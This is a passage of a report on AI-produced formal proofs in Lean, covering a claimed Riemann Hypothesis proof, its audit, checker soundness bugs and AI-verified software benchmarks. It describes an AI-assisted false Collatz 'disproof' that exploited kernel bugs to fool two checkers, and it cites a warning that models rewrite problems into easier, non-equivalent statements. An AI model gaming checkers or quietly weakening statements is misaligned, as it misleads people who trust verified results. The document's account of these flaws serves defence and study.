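Alpöge's timeline covers less than six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins on the day of OpenAI's release, and according to thezvi, the first entry is a result OpenAI announced that day. Alpöge wrote that he had recognized one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. OpenAI's many manuscripts therefore helped at least one reader quickly, although he was an expert and had a powerful AI model to follow up the idea.

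His note describes ideas that he and Claude worked out and then "also formalized", so the reasoning behind the code was partly informal. The Lean proof came first only in that it was the first complete version others could examine.

#### Why there was no paper

Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. For the parts Claude understood better than he did, he paraphrased a machine-written summary, and he warned that these descriptions might make no sense. He did not want to attach an unreadable machine-written text to the problem, and he felt unable to wait any longer. Because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, he denied that the company's finances explained the timing.

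A footnote in the note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which many reports took as the length of the proof. Hindustan Times described the written version as a machine-generated draft. On 23 November, Alpöge said the figure was a joke. In the post quoted by Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable, "so I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", meaning he had made the text as long as possible. The page count therefore doesn't indicate how long a sensible written proof would be.

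He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The code shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems, made with colleagues and Claude. The theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and four versions of a generalization about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. One edition of the proof has about 76,000 lines, and another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000.

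Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this would have removed only about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau instead expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it across file boundaries, and repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments.

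Claude wrote all of the new Lean code and its documentation. According to ITHome, no mathematician had read it in full, and no paper came with it. Lean's kernel checks a rewritten proof the same way it checks the original, so developers could replace nearly everything in five days without anyone having to understand either version.

#### Attempts at a readable proof

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page explanation on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, the ceiling on the weighted sum over primes. Unlike the finished Lean proof, the draft has gaps. It reduces that inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

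Two longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages and Naskręcki's of 1,155, follow the argument step by step. AI systems wrote much of the text, and nobody had independently reviewed either account when Root.cz described them. Lean checked the code but not the commentary, so the explanations could be wrong even though the proof is correct. A reader would have to compare the text with the code to find any errors.

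Olga Holtz posted the most compact attempt, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), on 2 December. Her derivation needs the prime sum only at fourth powers, such as 1, 16 and 81, and only on average. She states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound the argument depends on. Rubinstein's and Holtz's accounts make the route from the ceiling to the hypothesis easier to follow, but both leave the hardest part of the proof unfinished.

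The formalization delay for this theorem is negative, because the machine-checked proof came out before any complete informal one. When Holtz's paper appeared 12 days later, there was still no complete informal proof.

### What mathematicians miss in each case

Mathematicians don't know whether the theorems in October's unformalized manuscripts are true, and Buzzard said the community would take time to accept the results. Few people doubt the theorem in the Riemann proof, but they lack an explanation for it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

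A theorem can be useful even to people who don't understand its proof. Many published results that assumed the Riemann Hypothesis no longer need that assumption, and other systems can build on the code. On 29 November Axiom announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions. Its Lean proof assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and Root.cz did not yet regard the result as fully confirmed.

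Other benefits depend on people understanding the proof. Pasten told Scientific American that a proof that was both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", because it would complete a partial dictionary between areas of mathematics, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports. Speaking more generally about AI proofs to The Indian Express in October, Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, asked whether a theorem counts as proven if someone proves it in the woods and nobody can understand it. In a lecture that month, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding mathematics. He warned that solving them too quickly could stifle the ideas that people would have found on the way.

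The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the $1 million prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that understanding the proof would take time.

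## 2026: What a passed check does not settle

The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for the Riemann proof a day after its release, although nobody had read its 17 million lines. An accepted formal proof can still mislead people if a bug makes the checker accept an invalid proof, or if the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal one. A checker bug of this kind became known only four months before the release.

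### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` three days later and reported the bug. `False` is Lean's name for a statement that can't be true, and anything follows from it, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report and released a corrected version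 that day.

The mistake was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. A family tree, for example, might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Because this definition refers to itself inside another type (the list), the kernel generates an auxiliary type to deal with it. Some types accept a parameter that they never use, and the kernel left such parameters out of the auxiliary type. It therefore never checked what the author had put there and could accept a meaningless expression.

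Ordinary Lean code can't exploit this, because the software that translates source code into the kernel's language also checks the parameter. An attacker has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He argued that the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

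De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. AI helped produce the disproof, but he does not attribute the faulty kernel code to AI.

### One proof that fooled two checkers

An unrelated bug let the disproof also pass nanoda, the independent checker that Anthropic later used on its Fermat proof. nanoda examined the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to verify a type name in one kind of expression, and the disproof put such an expression in that parameter. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had been available for a week, but the disproof passed the older version.

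Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that AI models had become strong enough to find such bugs. Other discoveries that summer support his suggestion. Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026), and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Trail of Bits found the flaw behind its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. That flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

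The Collatz episode raised doubts about whether independent checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. Outside checking requires Lean to store a full record of each proof, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He is the original developer of Isabelle, a rival proof assistant that doesn't need such records, but he acknowledged that Isabelle has had serious bugs too.

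De Moura partly answered Paulson in an account published two days later. After the Collatz bug, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The independent checker nanoda caught all of them. But Selsam was deliberately looking for weaknesses, so Paulson may still be right that, in practice, no independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

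Independent checkers protect better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. An honest prover is very unlikely to stumble on two unrelated bugs in the same step, but someone who wants to cheat can search for a bug in each checker and build a proof that uses both. The defence is to have many checkers and keep them all up to date. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and describes a public site where anyone can submit another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. That holds only if the versions were written independently. lean4lean, the checker written in Lean, also had the Collatz bug because its author had copied the design of that part from the official kernel.

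### Certifying the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any theorem "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

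The last question covers several doubts, and the Lean and Mathlib communities needed a different check for each. The table lists the doubts and what people did about them.

| Doubt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The statement may not be the Riemann Hypothesis | People read the definition | It is Mathlib's, and Alpöge did not write it |
| The code may not compile | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and identical proof files |
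| The code may prove something else | Two tools compared the statements | All five theorems matched |
| The proof may assume what it claims to prove | Lean listed its axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Malicious code may interfere with the check | Checkers read an inert copy | Accepted |
| Lean's kernel may have a bug | Independent checkers ran on the proof | Accepted |
| Lean's logic may be flawed | Two checkers with their own correctness proofs ran on it | Accepted |

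A Lean project can compile without errors even if the build skips the file with the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to make sure that the build includes that file.

The inert copy guards against a different problem, malicious code. Compiling Lean code can run programs that its author wrote, and a malicious one could tamper with the kernel. Hulin's bug could be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The certifiers therefore had Lean export the finished proof as a list of definitions and proof terms, which a checker reads as data and never runs. The comparator tool works similarly. According to the Lean reference manual, it builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it, and replays it where the submitted code can't reach. The manual's examples of high-risk cases include proof competitions with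 large rewards and "unaligned AI".

An inert copy would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, because the invalid expression was part of the proof itself. According to the release notes for the fix (Lean, 2026), the bug worked even with comparator. Only a checker without the bug could have caught it, so the communities also needed several checkers.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the results. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that nanoda accepted the Riemann proof in about 28 minutes and a newer checker, con-leche, in just over three. lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. Because lean4lean shares some of its design with the official kernel, its acceptance is weaker evidence than nanoda's.

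The joint statement reported by Mint (2026) emphasizes two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, both of which have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. If those proofs are right, neither a programming mistake like the Collatz bug nor a contradiction in Lean's logic could have led them to accept a false theorem. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* names nanoda instead of con-ron as the second verified checker, but the joint statement is the better source because it comes from the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib.

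Even a verified checker depends on assumptions. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so a correctness proof that covers all of Lean's logic has to assume something stronger. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites an earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory remains consistent after adding certain extremely large infinite sets. Mathematicians have studied such sets for decades without finding a contradiction. A proof about a checker's code also doesn't normally cover the compiler or the computer that runs it, so it is worth repeating the check on different machines. According to ENTER.CO, a separate rebuild on a machine without a network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file.

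Some checks took longer than a day. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November the official kernel was still checking the complete exported proof, although it had already accepted each file separately. Sutherland nevertheless put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

According to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure on the day of the release. His remaining worry was about the statement. He called Lean robust but said people have to be careful that it "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

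### A hard conjecture made easy by rounding

A small slip in a formal statement can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/x, where x is a positive whole number. For n = 5, for example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture resisted proof for decades. Here is a natural way to write it in Lean:

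```lean
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist", and ∧ means "and". The statement reads just like the conjecture, but it is easy to prove because all its numbers have type ℕ, the natural numbers, and Lean rounds division of natural numbers down. So 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. For every n from 5 upwards, x = y = z = 2 works, because the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The other three cases need only a few more values. When n is 2, for example, the left side is 2, and x = 1, y = 1 and z = 2 give 1 + 1 + 0.

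The kernel and every other checker would accept this proof. It would use only the standard axioms, and comparator would confirm that it matches the statement. To repair the statement, its author has to write `(4 : ℚ) / n`, which makes Lean use fractions.

Another possible slip in the repaired version would be harmless. Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero, so if the statement did not require x, y and z to be positive, a prover could set z = 0 and use only two fractions. But two fractions can always be turned into three, because 1/x = 1/(x + 1) + 1/(x(x + 1)). For instance, 1/2 = 1/3 + 1/6. Omitting the requirement therefore gives an equivalent statement. A reviewer needs to know some mathematics, as well as Lean's conventions, to see that this slip is harmless while the first ruins the statement.

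A language model can introduce such a slip while searching for something it can prove. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) warns that models sometimes rewrite a problem to make it easier without showing that the new version is equivalent to the original.

### Why the Riemann Hypothesis was easy to audit

Anyone who wants to know what Alpöge's 17 million lines prove has to read only Mathlib's definition:

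```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that every complex zero s of the zeta function has real part ½, unless s is a negative even number or 1. Lean doesn't round the `1 / 2` here because the real part of s is a real number.

The definition is correct even though it requires that s is not 1, a condition the usual statement doesn't include. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return something for every input, and Mathlib's version returns about −0.98 there. That isn't 0, so the condition excludes no zeros.

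Loeffler and Stoll added this statement to Mathlib more than a year before there was a proof, so they could not have tailored it to Claude's argument. They describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In the same project, they used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... contain infinitely many primes. That is good evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong definition usually makes known theorems impossible to prove. The American Institute of Mathematics also uses Mathlib's definition to state the hypothesis in a single line in a list of open problems written in Lean.

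After Alpöge's release, Sutherland also tested the statement by checking whether the Lean proof yields other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, according to HeadTopics.

#### When the definitions are new

The Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize Problem, was much harder to audit. The task is to prove that a theory physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound, and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced on 26 October that an unreleased model had proved the first part. Stating in Lean that such a theory exists requires defining it first, and a mistake in the definition could make the statement trivial.

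OpenAI asked five outside physicists to judge the result, and they took until 10 November to say they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page informal proof. Lean's kernel had checked the formal proof, but it could not check whether the definitions described the physicists' theory.

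Tools for comparing statements also work less well when a prover has to supply a definition. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute asked in May 2025 how a tool could confirm that a theorem is still "the same" after somebody fills in a `sorry` in a definition. He mentioned contest problems in which the solver must provide both the answer and the proof.

Problem 1 of the 2024 olympiad, for example, asks for every real number α with a certain property, and the answer is the even integers. A prover could instead answer "the set of all α that have the property" and prove in one step that this is correct. The proof would be valid, so a person (or a rule about which answers count) has to reject the answer because it only restates the question.

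### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A correct statement with a valid Lean proof doesn't show that an accompanying English proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) start *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* with a simple example. They wrote a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the factors give −1 and the expression gives 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof that uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the kernel accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

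Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of difference in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its derivatives in terms of another function's derivatives. To control m derivatives of the first function, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of the second. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. At another point, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

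These differences probably don't threaten the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They show that resolving the ambiguities in such texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve for all inputs. This worst-case result still allows a translator to succeed on nearly all the texts that people actually write, and how often one does has to be measured.

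### How often translated statements are wrong

A useful error rate would give the share of machine-translated statements that experts judge to have changed the original's meaning. Much of the available data measures something else, such as how many translated statements Lean accepts as well formed, which is the easiest thing to count. The Erdős–Straus statement above would pass that test. If Lean accepts 95 of 100 translations, the number of faithful ones could be anything from 0 to 95.

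Other researchers train a model to judge whether a translation matches its source. Jiang and colleagues conclude that one such model, FormalAlign, may reduce the work of human reviewers but can't establish that two statements mean the same thing. They also note that translation systems use different tasks and evaluators, which makes it hard to combine their results into one error rate.

The record of proof writing is much clearer, since AI systems have earned perfect scores on ProofBench and the Putnam. In most of the major results, people wrote or checked the main formal statements. Experts wrote the statements for AlphaProof, ByteDance and Harmonic, and Anthropic's team wrote the goal for the Fermat run. When MathArena had GPT-5.4 translate theorems from new research papers, experts checked the translations.

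Proof writing therefore seems to have caught up sooner than writing and auditing statements, but this is inferred from the work people still do. Current models may already write good statements most of the time. AxiomProver produced its own Lean statement for the problem about square-free digit walks, and the human authors were satisfied enough to publish the result. People still have to check because Lean gives no error when a valid statement expresses the wrong claim.

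After a proof passes Lean, people still have to check that its formal statement matches the intended theorem. This takes little work for a theorem like Fermat's, where they had to read only one formal statement. OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs for 300 main results. If a specialist needed a full day to compare each formal statement with its manuscript, the work would take 300 days, far less than the decades it could take to referee the results without Lean proofs. But better provers don't shorten those 300 days, and a result that needs new definitions, like Yang–Mills, can take a committee two weeks.

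## 2025 to 2026: Proving software correct

Most proposed safety uses of formal proof concern programs, and software has its own gap between informal and formal evidence. Programmers usually check a program's outputs on some test inputs, which doesn't establish how it behaves on the rest, whereas a proof can cover every input. In 2025, AI models could often write small programs that passed their tests but could rarely prove them correct. By mid-2026, they could do both for single functions but still struggled with larger codebases.

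### A sorting function

The benchmark paper *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that verified programming involves writing an implementation, a specification and a proof. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the implementation does the sorting, the specification states that the output must contain the same numbers in order, and the proof shows that the implementation meets the specification.

The specification says what counts as correct. An obvious first attempt is to require that the output be in order:

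```lean
def InOrder (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

In words, for every list `xs`, no number in the output is larger than a later one. The following program meets this specification:

```lean
def useless (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem useless_ok : InOrder useless := by
  intro _
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

`useless` ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list is in order, so the proof is valid and the kernel accepts it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Lean calls this `Perm`, for permutation:

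```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`useless` now fails on any list with a number in it. A specification can also be too strict. With `<` in place of `≤`, no program could satisfy `Sorts`, because the list 2, 2 can't be arranged so that the first number is smaller than the second.

The code is a separate job. This version sorts the rest of the list, then puts the first number where it belongs:

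```lean
def place (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [a]
  | b :: bs => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: bs else b :: place a bs

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | a :: as => place a (sort as)
```

Given the list 3, 1, 2, insertion sort starts with 2, puts 1 before it, then puts 3 after both. A programmer might test only a few lists like this one.

The proof that `sort` satisfies `Sorts` needs one lemma showing that `place` keeps an ordered list ordered, and another showing that it adds the given number and changes nothing else. The theorem then follows by induction, because the empty list is already sorted and the lemmas cover each call to `place`.

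Even the corrected specification doesn't require the program to be fast. A program that tried arrangements one by one until it found one in order would satisfy it, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements.

### Scores on single functions

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 189 small programming problems in Lean that separately measures writing code, writing specifications and proving that the code meets them. It uses test cases to check the code and to help judge the specifications. If a function should remove the 3 from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a good specification must accept the output 1, 2, 4, 5 and reject 1, 2, 4.

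With one attempt at each task, OpenAI's o3 got 72.6 per cent of the code right, 52.3 per cent of the specifications and 4.9 per cent of the proofs. For the proof task, it was given correct code and a correct specification, so its low score did not come from mistakes in either. When it had to produce all three from an English description, it succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time. The gap between its scores for code alone and for fully verified code was 69 percentage points, similar to the widest gaps between English and Lean in mathematics.

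Letting models revise their proofs using Lean's error messages raised the best proof score to 20.1 per cent after 64 rounds. Specialized systems then did much better. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports 96.8 per cent for Aristotle, the system that reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad. In May 2026 Logical Intelligence (2026) announced 100 per cent for its AlephProver and said that the Verina team had confirmed the score. Both are company figures, and models may have seen some answers in training, since the problems are public and the Verina team wrote proofs for 46 of them. But the rise from 5 to nearly 100 per cent in about a year is probably too large for memorization alone to explain.

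#### Easier in Dafny than in Lean

The choice of formal language makes a large difference. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus. They use "vericoding" to mean writing code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

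| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | Verina's problems, at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | Claude Opus 4.1, 68% | 87% |
| Verus | 44% | GPT-5, 31% | 47% |
| Lean | 27% | GPT-5, 18% | 25% |

The last column uses translations of mostly the same problems, so harder problems can't be the main reason for Lean's low score. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 68 per cent of the tasks in Dafny and 11 per cent in Lean.

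Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, leave much of the proof to an automatic solver. The programmer supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats, and the solver tries to fill in the rest. In Lean, whoever writes the proof has to choose the tactics. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean scores were also low because models had mostly learned to use it for mathematics. They also point out that five rounds of feedback per problem are far fewer than a person writing Lean would get.

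Models were already good at a narrower task in Dafny, proving that existing code is correct. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the best score for a single model rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025.

### Verified against the wrong specification

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 Lean problems, is stricter about specifications. A model reads an English description, writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. It then has to write code and prove that the code meets the reference. In the original test, the best systems completed one of the problems.

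About a year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the same problems to coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result was 59 of 161. Mistakes in 80 of the benchmark's reference specifications caused many of the remaining failures. The CLEVER team had designed the specifications to prevent empty solutions, but after reviewing these findings, it accepted all of them.

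In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". For example, the specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list should require that *if* the list isn't empty, the output is its largest number. With "and", it would also require every list to be non-empty. That is false for the empty list, so no program could satisfy it. Two other problems could be solved only by settling an open conjecture, one of them about the Collatz sequence.

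Some of the mistakes made the problems easier. Claude proved 104 programs correct against the reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications did not express the intended requirements. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that roughly 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had poorly translated ones.

When Claude wrote its own specifications, it turned the description into a proved program for 151 of the 157 solvable problems (96 per cent). This figure depends on the specifications being right, which Claude judged itself and Sosso and colleagues then inspected.

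### Whole repositories

A real program has many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 multi-file projects adapted from existing software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent has 90 minutes per project, can run Lean throughout, and succeeds only if it proves every specification.

The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects when it had to write both the code and the proofs. It completed 25 when the code was supplied, so having to write the code did not lower its total. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight when writing both and ten when the code was supplied. No agent completed the hardest ten projects under either condition.

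The GPT-5.5 agent proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications but finished only 63 per cent of the projects. The unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing facts about how the whole program behaves. In the projects that agents finished, helper lemmas typically made up more than 70 per cent of the proof text, and nearly all the solutions used at least one lemma for several specifications. Agents that tried to prove each specification separately did worse, much as LEAP scored lower on olympiad problems when it could not share lemmas.

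In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these projects with their own code, compared with 201 for the supplied code. The new programs were correct but less efficient. The specifications allowed this, just as the sorting specification allows a program that tries every arrangement.

The time limit probably lowered some scores, since Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when time ran out. The test also predates the Claude models that earned perfect scores on ProofBench. On VeriSoftBench, a collection of proof tasks from Lean software projects where, again, the code already exists, Logical Intelligence reports 94 per cent for AlephProver and 69 per cent for Aristotle. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* says the comparison covers 100 tasks, a fifth of the full set.

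### An operating system in 102 days

People have used AI on much larger programs than these. The table lists four projects from 2026. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is another proof assistant.

| Project | Language | Lines of formal text | Time | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage of the CertiRocq compiler | Rocq | About 6,000 | 94.5 hours | Guidance and a similar human proof to adapt |
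| Borrow checker for the Move language | Lean | 39,000 | 27 working days | New proof strategies |
| xv6 operating system kernel | Rocq | 1.6 million | 102 days | Overall plan and much of the intermediate design |
| Signal's encryption library | Lean | 6.5 million | Not reported | Scope, joint work on specifications, review of flagged code |

A human example helped Claude with the compiler proof. According to Paraskevopoulou, human experts had taken several months to write a 4,200-line proof for a closely related stage, and she told Claude to adapt that proof's technique. People wrote none of the new proof code. In the Move project, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the rules that stop programs from misusing references to data. He estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases, but according to Lean's June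 presentation, the part about calls between functions still took two days and needed human insight.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give the most detailed account in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Claude Code wrote the proofs, about 240 lines of Rocq for every line of the kernel. The two researchers did not have to read the proofs, but they did have to design the framework and many of the intermediate specifications. Their prompts to the agents contained about three times as much text as the paper.

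The main theorem describes what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system may output only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. For this to hold, the kernel has to manage memory, interrupts and several processor cores correctly, even if the power fails. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and another in the standard formal model of the processor, on which the whole proof depends.

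The theorem, whose proof runs to 1.6 million lines, limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that hung silently would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest checking this by running xv6 in an emulator and typing the command, which shows that the real system does respond.

#### zlib and the software underneath

A general-purpose AI also converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, then proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The theorem covers data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte.

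The same theorem would hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. The Lean version also passed the library's tests, which is better evidence that it compresses data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing the verified program, which means running it on large numbers of unusual inputs. This revealed a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write outside its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need when they run, and the theorem did not cover the runtime.

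### Compared with seL4

seL4 is the usual standard for verified systems software. It was the first complete general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof connecting an abstract description of its behaviour to its C code, according to *PROMISE* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the effort at twenty years, and at six for CompCert, a verified C compiler. For seL4, this makes sense only as the combined labour of a team, since its developers published the proof in 2009, a few years after they started.

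If both xv6 researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, which is less than one working year. That is at least a twentyfold reduction, but the projects aren't equivalent. The seL4 team had to develop many of its own methods, while the xv6 researchers built on an existing logic for concurrent programs and an existing processor model. seL4 also has proofs of security properties. The xv6 proof doesn't rule out data leaking from one process to another or guarantee that every process eventually gets to run.

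In other respects, xv6 was harder to verify. Its proof covers the compiled machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, and it handles several cores running kernel code at once. The comparison is evidence of a large saving in labour, but the factor of twenty is rough.

### What carries over from mathematics

The same provers now work on both mathematics and software. AlephProver has a perfect score on Verina and has proved 668 of 672 problems in a collection from past Putnam exams. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero used it with Aristotle to verify cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, 2026). Other tools translated the Rust code into Lean, leaving the provers ordinary Lean theorems to prove. Lean's kernel checks these the same way it checks theorems about numbers, so developers can reuse both the training method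 and the practice of making many attempts at a proof.

Software lacks a counterpart to Mathlib's broad collection of shared results. CSLib, a newer computer science library for Lean, is meant to become one. Large projects also often have their own tools, which a model may know little about. In one example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognized that a theorem came from seL4 but could not correctly use `wp`, a specialized tactic that seL4's proofs rely on.

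A finished proof about a program can also stop working. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-handling code that he had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a language with an automatic prover. The code had not changed and was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer prove it. He expected the repair to take several days, so he gave it to an AI agent. Unlike a mathematical theorem, a program also changes as people add features, and each change may invalidate some of its proofs.

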